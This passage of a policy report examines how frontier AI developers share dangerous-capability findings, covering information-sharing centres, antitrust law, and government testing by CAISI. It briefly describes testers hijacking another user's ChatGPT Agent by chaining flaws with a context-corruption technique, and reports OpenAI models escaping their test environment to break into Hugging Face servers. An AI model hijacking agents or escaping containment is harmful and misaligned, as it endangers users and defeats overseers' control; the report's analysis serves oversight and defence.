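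Progress on the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft memo was circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' existing work. The government does not appear to have opened the center since then.

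In July 2026 the government meanwhile launched Gold Eagle, which WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the flaw can go to Gold Eagle, but Gold Eagle isn't designed to handle the discovery that a model has become much better at finding flaws. By November the White House also had an AI task force, which did not include CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported experts' fears that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA's absence is also a poor sign for the AI-ISAC, because the agency belongs to the department that is supposed to lead it.

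Some people in the field would prefer not to have a new centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology sector's own ISAC (IT-ISAC), makes this case. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. Both speak for existing channels, so the advice suits their interests. It is probably right for cyber threats, where the existing centres have the contacts. It is less useful for biology, because neither the established ISACs nor the AI-ISAC as planned has a clear place for a result like 30 against 15.

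Official status and public funding also complicate sharing. AI is not among the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add it, with CISA in charge of cyber threats. Designation could bring AI companies free federal services and threat intelligence, but Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which should lead. Federal support can also disappear. *'It's not over'* (CIS, 2026) describes an established cyber information-sharing centre that had to carry on without its federal funding. An AI-ISAC that depended on one department's budget would run the same risk.

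### Why a company might stay silent

A channel with good labels and sensible rules can still carry very little information. A company that reports a dangerous ability shows its rivals how far it has got. It may also give a regulator a reason to act and create a document that a future plaintiff could use against it. If it says nothing, it still receives everyone else's warnings. The forum acknowledges that sharing soon loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive harm.

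A made-up example shows how strong the temptation to withhold findings is. Suppose there are six companies, and a company that sends a finding loses 3 points while each of the other five gains 1. If every company sends one finding, each gains 5 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. A company that withholds its finding while the others send theirs gains 5. Whatever the others do, each company is 3 points better off withholding, but if they all withhold, they all end up with zero.

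Members have more reason to share findings because they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a company saves 3 points by withholding a finding, but the others discover this and stop sending it theirs, so it loses 2 points in every later round. Over ten later rounds it would lose 20 points, so withholding loses more than it saves on average if the chance of discovery is above 15%. Over three later rounds, the chance would have to be above 50%.

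A company that withholds a finding is quite likely to be found out once the model is on sale, since rivals can test it themselves and the system card may show what the company knew. Discovery is much less likely if the company uses the model only internally. Expulsion would also be an odd punishment, because the company's customers would be no safer and the other members would lose whatever it might have reported later, so members may well hesitate to expel it.

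Developers give up more by sharing some kinds of finding than others. Reporting a jailbreak that works on every company's model takes little sacrifice and helps everyone. Reporting someone who copies a model may have no downside for the developer. A developer gives up much more by reporting a new ability in an unreleased model, which would explain why the forum's public examples contain so many jailbreaks.

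Companies have one selfish reason to tell rivals about dangerous abilities they find in their models. A developer that adds strict biology filters will annoy some legitimate customers, who may move to a competitor without such filters. If the developer can persuade its competitors that their models have the same abilities, they may add filters too, and the developer would then lose fewer customers.

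### Remedies

Legal protection is the remedy industry asks for most often. When the Department of Homeland Security replaced an older advisory council for critical infrastructure, it left out the liability protections that had let executives talk freely. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes the centre's security chief, Errol Weiss, as saying the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act shields companies that share cyber threat information, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) described it in November as close to expiry. Legal protection would reduce the sender's loss from sharing a finding, perhaps from 3 points to 2 in the example above,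 but it can't stop a rival from learning that the sender is ahead.

Anonymity could help, as it has in aviation. American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names before passing the lessons on. That works because there are many pilots. With six companies, of which perhaps two or three are about to release a leading model, a report of a striking new ability would practically identify its sender. Anonymity is more promising for jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models.

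*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a more ambitious system. Developers, outside testers and others who discover dangerous AI abilities would send evidence to a coordinator, which would assess it and pass the important reports to government agencies and companies able to defend against those abilities. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture of the two.

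With a coordinator, the developer in the invented trial would not need to work out who should hear about its result. A coordinator that received similar reports from three companies would also recognise an industry-wide trend before any of them did. If it had no model to sell, it could warn rivals about an ability without saying whose model had it, although the small number of companies again limits how useful this would be.

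The proposal borrows from the way security researchers disclose software flaws, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. In software, an outsider typically finds the flaw, tells the maker privately and forces it to act by threatening to publish after a set period, often 90 days. When an AI model has a dangerous ability, the developer is usually the one who finds it, and nobody else knows enough to set a deadline. There may also be no fix. A voluntary scheme would therefore leave developers with most of their incentive to stay silent.

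Compulsory reporting would change the incentive, but it would also give companies a reason to test less, or to stop a test as soon as it begins to look worrying, so that they have no bad news to report. A duty to report results therefore needs a matching duty to test properly, and someone has to judge whether the testing was good enough.

An industry regulator might do that. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described the model as FINRA, which regulates American brokerage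 firms on the industry's behalf. The new body would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined. Certified auditors could make it harder for a company to withhold test results, since they might see them. But rules about incidents would not cover the 30-against-15 result.

A less burdensome remedy would be for forum members to agree to file a short confidential report on every new model at a fixed point before release, even if they have found nothing. The forum's staff would hold the reports and alert other members only when a result crossed an agreed threshold. At present a company can withhold a finding by staying silent. Under this rule it would have to file a false report, which is riskier and which more employees would refuse to do. The reports would reveal much about members' release plans,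 so members would have to trust the staff a great deal. Models that are never released would need a separate rule.

### The developers outside

The forum still had six members in June 2026. They did not include Grok's developer xAI, France's Mistral, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

If all six members fix the problem found in the invented trial, an attacker can still switch to a seventh company's model. The benefit of the exchange therefore depends on how soon a non-member's model can give the same help. If that takes eight months, the fixes delay an attacker by eight months, but hospitals and companies that sell laboratory materials can use that time only if someone warns them too. A non-member about to release a model with the same ability would need the warning immediately, but members can't currently warn it under the agreement.

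Open-weight developers, which include several of the Chinese companies, would gain most from an early warning, because they can't recall a model after release.

Admitting xAI or Mistral to the exchange looks fairly simple, and the forum's planned pilot could begin with companies like these. Admitting Chinese developers would be much harder because members already use the channel to catch Chinese companies copying their models, and export controls may forbid members to send technical details abroad. A rival state could also learn what to build from a detailed finding. Members could share advice on filters, or a warning to test for a particular kind of ability before publishing weights, with much less risk. They could send this under TLP:GREEN or TLP:CLEAR, leaving out the task and the scoring rule.

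## What antitrust law lets rivals tell each other

The members of the Frontier Model Forum compete for the same customers, so their lawyers have a say in what they tell each other. Antitrust law prohibits agreements and exchanges of information that weaken competition between rivals. It does not forbid a company from warning another about a dangerous AI capability. But a warning can also reveal how good an unreleased model is or when it will go on sale, and companies that receive the same warning may all respond in the same way.

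### How American courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how courts apply it. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification.

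An exchange of information can lead to liability under section 1 of the Sherman Act in two ways. It can be evidence of a hidden agreement. If five companies swap price lists and all raise prices by 4% a week later, a jury may infer that they agreed to do so. The exchange can also be an unreasonable restraint of trade in itself, even if nobody agreed on a price. Courts judge the second kind of case under the rule of reason.

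The leading cases concern lumber, flooring and cardboard boxes. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers sent their trade association detailed reports on sales, stocks and production, and the association warned them against producing too much. The Supreme Court found a violation. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it allowed another association to circulate average costs and figures on past sales, which the association also made public. In *Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes with about 90% of a regional market told each other, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to stick to those prices, but the Court concluded that the exchange had kept prices from falling.

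The Court confirmed in *United States Gypsum* (1978) that even an exchange of prices is not illegal per se. The structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, a federal appeals court looked at how current and specific the data were and whether the public could see them. An exchange is riskier when a few companies dominate the market and when the information is recent, names individual firms and bears on price or output.

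Several of these factors weigh against an exchange among frontier AI developers. There are few leading developers, and a useful finding is recent and concerns a particular model. Secrecy also counts against the exchange, because information shared only among sellers doesn't help customers compare them. Hazardous findings have to stay private for reasons unrelated to competition, but a court would want to hear those reasons, so a written reason for withholding each part would also be useful here. The best argument for the exchange is that test tasks are not prices or production plans.

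In guidance for health care, American antitrust agencies once said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. The forum's six members could perhaps have met a similar standard by circulating anonymous averages from last quarter, but these would be useless to a developer releasing its next model in three weeks.

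### One trial, four ways to respond

The developer in the hypothetical trial, where 30 people succeeded with the model and 15 without it, wants to warn its rivals. Its legal risk depends on what else it tells them and on what the companies do next.

| What the companies do | How an American court would probably treat it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send the task, scoring rule and result | Rule of reason, with a good chance of approval | The result hints at how strong an unreleased model is |
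| Add the planned release date | Rule of reason, with much less sympathy | Rivals don't need the date to test their own models |
| Postpone separately after the same warning | Lawful if each company decided alone | The warning makes a hidden agreement easier to allege |
| Agree that nobody will release before a fix | Possibly illegal per se | It limits output, and safety may not count as a justification |

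Sharing the finding lets rivals fix their models and gives customers safer products. The harm to competition is likely to be small, and the developer can reduce it further by leaving out general performance scores and sending the material only to safety staff. The forum's limits on how the material is used would also help in court if members can show they followed them.

The developer's release date shows rivals how urgent the matter is, but it also reveals a business plan. A rival that knows the developer will launch in March can take its time over its own launch, or offer customers a discount in February. The developer could convey the urgency without the date by writing "test this before your next release".

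An innocent company could most easily get into trouble by deciding independently to postpone its launch. Suppose all five rivals run the task, find the same ability and put off their launches within a month. Each may have decided alone, but a plaintiff will see a private message followed by five delays. To protect itself, each company should record its own reasons for waiting and not tell the others what it intends to do. Keeping those plans private is worse for safety, though, because a company willing to wait only if the others wait can't find out whether they will.

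An agreement to delay carries by far the greatest legal risk. Felstead argues that it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, which a court could treat as a limit on output and condemn per se. It might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry cannot defend a restraint by arguing otherwise. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market.

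The antitrust risk also depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, and the others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also be good evidence of an agreement between the companies.

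Private lawsuits make the legal risk greater than the views of federal officials alone suggest. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers three times the damages. Suppose several companies jointly delay a release, depriving 10 million subscribers of a better model for a month, and a jury values the loss at $2 each. The damages would be $20 million and the award $60 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

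Subscribers have already brought a case of this kind. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation to slow AI development, and leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, publicly welcomed it the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies six days later on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to show that a series of public statements amounted to an agreement, which looks difficult. Still, the suit came so quickly that company lawyers may be more cautious about approving private calls between safety teams.

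### The European test

European competition law applies to American companies when their conduct affects the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is so likely to harm competition that the authorities need not prove it had any effect. For any other exchange of information, they must compare the market with what it would have been without the exchange.

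Rivals can engage in a concerted practice without reaching an agreement, if they knowingly coordinate instead of facing the uncertainty of competition. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a single meeting could be enough. Courts presume that a company which learns a rival's plans and stays in the market will take them into account. A safety engineer who opens an email containing a competitor's launch date may therefore create an antitrust problem for the company, which should object promptly and in writing.

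Sending the task and the result would probably count as a technical exchange, which the authorities would judge by its effects. Sharing the release date is riskier, because information about future intentions can make an exchange a restriction by object. Agreeing to delay the release is riskier still, because Article 101 expressly lists limits on production and technical development among its examples of forbidden conduct.

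The companies would have one defence that American law hardly offers. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies have to prove that all four conditions are met. A short delay while everyone installs the same filter might qualify, but an open-ended one would be hard to justify. The fair-share condition would also pose a problem, because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

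In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over technical talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. Technical talks about a public hazard can thus produce a cartel in which every company does less to reduce the hazard. AI developers would be doing much the same if they agreed on the weakest acceptable biology filter.

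### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress has already settled much of what U.S. antitrust law lets rivals tell each other about computer security. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as protecting companies from liability, including antitrust liability, when they share cyber threat indicators with each other or the federal government.

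A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. The statute's examples include suspicious probing, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that could compromise the system or the data in it.

A previously unknown flaw that a model finds in hospital software easily fits this definition. A jailbreak is less clear. A prompt that gets past a model's filter defeats a control, but the Act is written for controls that protect computers and data, and a filter on weapons questions protects people. The 30-against-15 result almost certainly falls outside the definition, because the model is working as designed, nobody has broken into anything, and the eventual victims would be people rather than computers. A chemical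 finding would fail for the same reasons. Even a finding that a model has become much better at hacking is doubtful if it identifies no particular flaw or attack.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover a lot of what AI needs, though he would like Congress to add terms for distillation attacks. But no reasonable update to the definition of a cyber threat would cover a biological virus. The Act also doesn't protect exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans, so a company that reports a software flaw under it still can't mention its launch date.

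The Act's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, during a fight over government funding. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists antitrust protection among the safeguards that disappeared. The lapse did not make sharing illegal, but companies went back to relying on the rule of reason. In November 2025 Congress revived the Act until January 30, 2026, when it lapsed again. According to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026), President Trump signed a renewal on February 3 that lasted until September 30. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* adds that the renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, so it also covered companies that had kept sharing during the gaps.

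A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to December 11, 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026), so it was still in force in early December. Congress had not passed a replacement for the stopgap by November 30, when *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another temporary measure was the most likely outcome. The protections will continue only if that measure includes them.

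Hardly anyone opposes the Act itself. Roll Call reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal because he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Two bills from Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, would extend the Act to 2035. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to put a renewal of the same length into the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

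The lapses offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Alger (2026), *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, that some organizations stopped sharing entirely in 2025 until the protections returned. Daniel had not seen much change among those already sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might be discouraging newcomers. These are impressions from two people in the industry, not counts. If they are right, legal doubt may affect AI developers more than it affects an established cybersecurity group, because the developers are more like newcomers.

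### Ways to get reassurance under existing law

Before acting, a company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, offers advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that both often take months. They are therefore too slow for an urgent warning but could still cover a standing arrangement. The forum could ask once about its contacts, labels and permitted uses, then send any number of findings under the same rules. Because the department publishes requests and replies, the request would have to describe the procedure without including any actual finding. The delay is also partly up to the agencies, which promised in 2020 to answer requests about COVID-19 projects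 within a week.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. Just Security considers notification generally unavailable because fast-moving safety work rarely has a formal contract behind it. This objection seems weaker for the forum, whose members have already signed a formal contract.

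The agencies could reassure everyone at once with a policy statement, as they did for cybersecurity in April 2014. They had found that companies were reluctant to share threat information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. Their statement said that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing, because technical data about an attack is very different from prices or business plans. Most of that reasoning would apply equally well to a biology test. But the statement was about cyber threats, and in late 2024 the agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those urging them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity, which are conditions under which a company can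 be confident that its conduct is lawful.

Neither a business review letter nor a policy statement binds a private plaintiff or a state attorney general. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would offer more protection, because companies that act within it have a defence to antitrust claims. The president, or an official acting for him, can bring competitors together in supervised meetings to meet a need of national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would meet that need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Such an agreement could in principle cover a joint delay as well as an exchange, but the government would have to start and supervise the process, which is much too elaborate for an ordinary warning between two safety teams.

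### The safe harbour bill of July 2026

A Senate bill would add provisions on AI to antitrust law. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists a House version from the same day with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

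The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain AI risks, as long as safety was their exclusive purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent any other use of the information. The Act covers theft and distillation by hostile states, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI's potential to substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

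The 30-against-15 result would probably qualify, though a defendant might worry that the low end of the interval, 4 extra people in a hundred, isn't substantial help. The bill also protects work to identify and evaluate a risk, which a rival would be doing if it repeated the trial.

The word "exclusive" could cause more difficulty, because the bill allows no more than an insubstantial part of an action to serve another purpose, and the company has to prove its motives. A developer has a mixed motive if it warns its rivals partly in the hope that they will add strict filters too, so that it loses fewer customers. Its warning would be just as useful to the public, but the developer could lose the exemption if an email from its sales department revealed the commercial motive.

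The bill would also let competitors agree to delay or limit a model's development or release, which goes far beyond the 2015 Act. They would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but would not need its approval. The department could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall risk. The bill lists conduct it does not permit, including fixing prices and exchanging cost information. Unlike the 2015 Act's list, it leaves out future competitive planning, presumably because companies can't arrange a joint delay without discussing their plans.

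### How much the law deters

Meserole told Congress in June that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. He did not ask for an exemption; the forum has a policy against lobbying. Just Security quotes him as saying that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. That is more specific than most complaints about legal risk. But the article goes too far when it states that American companies are not working together against distillation, since three were reportedly sharing information about it in April. The article also recommends a bill that its writers helped to develop.

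The forum's history suggests that antitrust law slows sharing but doesn't stop it. Experts and lawyers spent about a year on the 2025 agreement, and members have exchanged jailbreaks and vulnerabilities since. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Antitrust law also gives a respectable excuse to companies that don't want to share information with rivals. Clearer law would remove that excuse, but those companies would still have commercial reasons to stay silent.

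Officials have reacted coldly to the idea of an exemption. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

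Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation but nearly as wary of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gives a panel's views on whether competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities need special antitrust protection. Most panelists opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if safety could excuse restraining competition, other social goals soon would too.

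These objections are strong against joint delay but fairly weak against sharing a finding. A delay benefits the companies already in the lead, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is motivated by caution or self-interest. Sending a test task to a rival's safety team offers much less opportunity for collusion. The two issues have been conflated, partly because the bill protects both and partly because the debate since September has been almost entirely about slowing down. A short statement from the agencies on dangerous capability findings, modelled on the one from 2014, would address most of what the forum asked for and need not mention delay. It would not stop private lawsuits, but a plaintiff would have a hard time proving that sharing a biology test raised subscription prices.

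Joint delay probably does need legislation, if the country wants to allow it. Felstead prefers a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that stop because a statute requires it are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption. But he considers this the least likely remedy in the near term.

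## Giving findings to a government

A developer that shares a finding with a government faces little antitrust risk, because the government does not sell a competing model. But officials may respond by ordering the developer to withdraw its model, public-records law may require them to release the finding, and hackers may steal it from government systems. Developers still give governments a good deal of information, some under voluntary agreements and some because a law requires it.

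### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements, with the body that later became CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not include every frontier developer.

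On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements to suit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as ongoing under updated memoranda of understanding. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so its agreement lets CAISI warn a company that the forum's members currently can't. Amazon and Meta belong to the forum but were not among CAISI's announced partners in May, so a developer with a warning for the whole American industry would need both channels.

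The developer mainly contributes early access to the model. It often also supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a tester can learn very little about a model's ability from its refusals. If a model refuses to answer 90 of 100 questions about a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards work on those 90 wordings, but almost nothing about whether the model could have answered them. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure the model's ability, then turn them back on and measure how easily an attacker could get around them.

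A model without safeguards is also especially dangerous to share. The risk is much smaller if testers use it remotely on the developer's servers than if they hold a copy of its files. CAISI's announcement does not specify which arrangement applies.

CAISI shares its results with the developer, and the two work together on repairs. The agreements give CAISI no power to require changes, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, refers only to "voluntary product improvements". The agreements also cover research and testing after release, so a developer can ask CAISI to check whether a repair worked.

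After the hypothetical trial, in which 30 people succeeded with the model and 15 without it, the developer could give CAISI the stand-in task, the scoring rule and access to the unguarded model. Repeating the trial would take another 200 people and perhaps months, so CAISI would more likely ask the model the task's questions directly and have specialists grade the answers. It could then test other companies' models the same way.

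The specialists would come through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST created it in November 2024 to develop new tests, assess national security risks jointly and run exercises in which experts play the attacker. Its fields include biological and chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological security, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Officials from several agencies can join a CAISI evaluation and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

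The taskforce's biologists might tell the developer only that the result is serious and that it should fix the problem before release. The developer can decide about the launch from that advice, even without knowing the biologists' reasons. NIST's announcements give no example of the taskforce changing a company's plans, so its value to developers is plausible but largely undocumented.

### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

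*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the best published case of a privately shared government finding that led to a repair. CAISI's testers found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first considered the vulnerabilities "useless" to an attacker because other protections stood in the way.

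The testers then combined the flaws with a known technique for hijacking AI agents, which corrupts the context data an agent uses to decide what to do. This let them take over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. CAISI reported the attack privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Both parties had an interest in publicising a success, but OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the unflattering admission that its engineers had misjudged the problem. The case is good evidence that a government tester can find something the developer has seen and dismissed, particularly when an attack combines conventional hacking with weaknesses specific to AI models. NIST says the same work, which CAISI did with its British counterpart, also led Anthropic to make concrete security improvements.

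This evidence is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A company can close a security hole in a day and then disclose it with little risk, but it can't remove a model's knowledge of virology so quickly, and the details of such a finding stay hazardous even after the company improves its filters. The company would also lose far more by delaying a model than by fixing code.

### Gold Eagle

If a model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the finding can go to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the U.S. government opened on July 14, 2026, under Executive Order 14409. Gold Eagle takes in reports of software vulnerabilities, especially the large numbers that AI now produces. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes how it screens incoming reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure, which gives a software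 maker time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it, open a case on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). The finder, the maker and officials can work on the case in private on this platform, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built.

Almost anyone can report a flaw this way. People can submit reports through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The address has changed since the launch. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would open a successor, VINCE-NT, on September 17 and accept reports only there after November 17. The old portal stays open for reports to the university's team, so a developer could easily file there and wait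 in vain for the agency to act.

The government has disclosed much less about who else is involved. The White House (2026) announced that open-source software groups and critical infrastructure companies had helped build the system but named none of them. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to take part but noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. A week later, Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, still could not identify the private companies. The Treasury hosts the clearinghouse and, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, manages it with CISA and the Department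 of War.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies in August for the programme's terms of participation, the names of its participants and its legal authority. It sued on September 1 after receiving no records. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that officials had shown the terms to selected AI companies while withholding them from the public and Congress. A complaint gives one side of a dispute, but the White House announcement does omit all three items that Protect Democracy requested.

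The secrecy seems misplaced. Gold Eagle has to conceal unrepaired flaws, but an attacker would gain little from a blank copy of the participation agreement. A hospital or a small software company needs that agreement to decide whether to join. The case for withholding participants' names is stronger, because a spy could use them to choose whose staff to approach, although most of the likely names are easy to guess.

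Gold Eagle's usefulness is also uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported experts' doubts a month after the launch. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, expected most finders to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needed national coordination. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security warned that the university's coordination team had too few analysts for a programme of this size, but thought that removing duplicates and routing fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government did it well. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

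The Gold Eagle clearinghouse accepts reports of software flaws, not findings about a model's abilities. If a developer's new model finds 40 flaws in hospital systems where its predecessor found 3, the developer can report the 40 flaws to Gold Eagle, but the increase itself should be reported to CAISI, as should the 30-against-15 result. Incidents also have their own channels. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their environment during internal testing and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy asks in its complaint whether Gold Eagle would accept a report of such a case. It probably would not, since Wiley Rein says in its alert that companies should keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels.

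### Reports that the law requires

California, New York and the European Union require some reporting. Their confidentiality rules determine what happens to a hazardous detail after a company files it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer files | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Critical safety incidents, with other duties modelled on California's | A report on each model that poses systemic risk |
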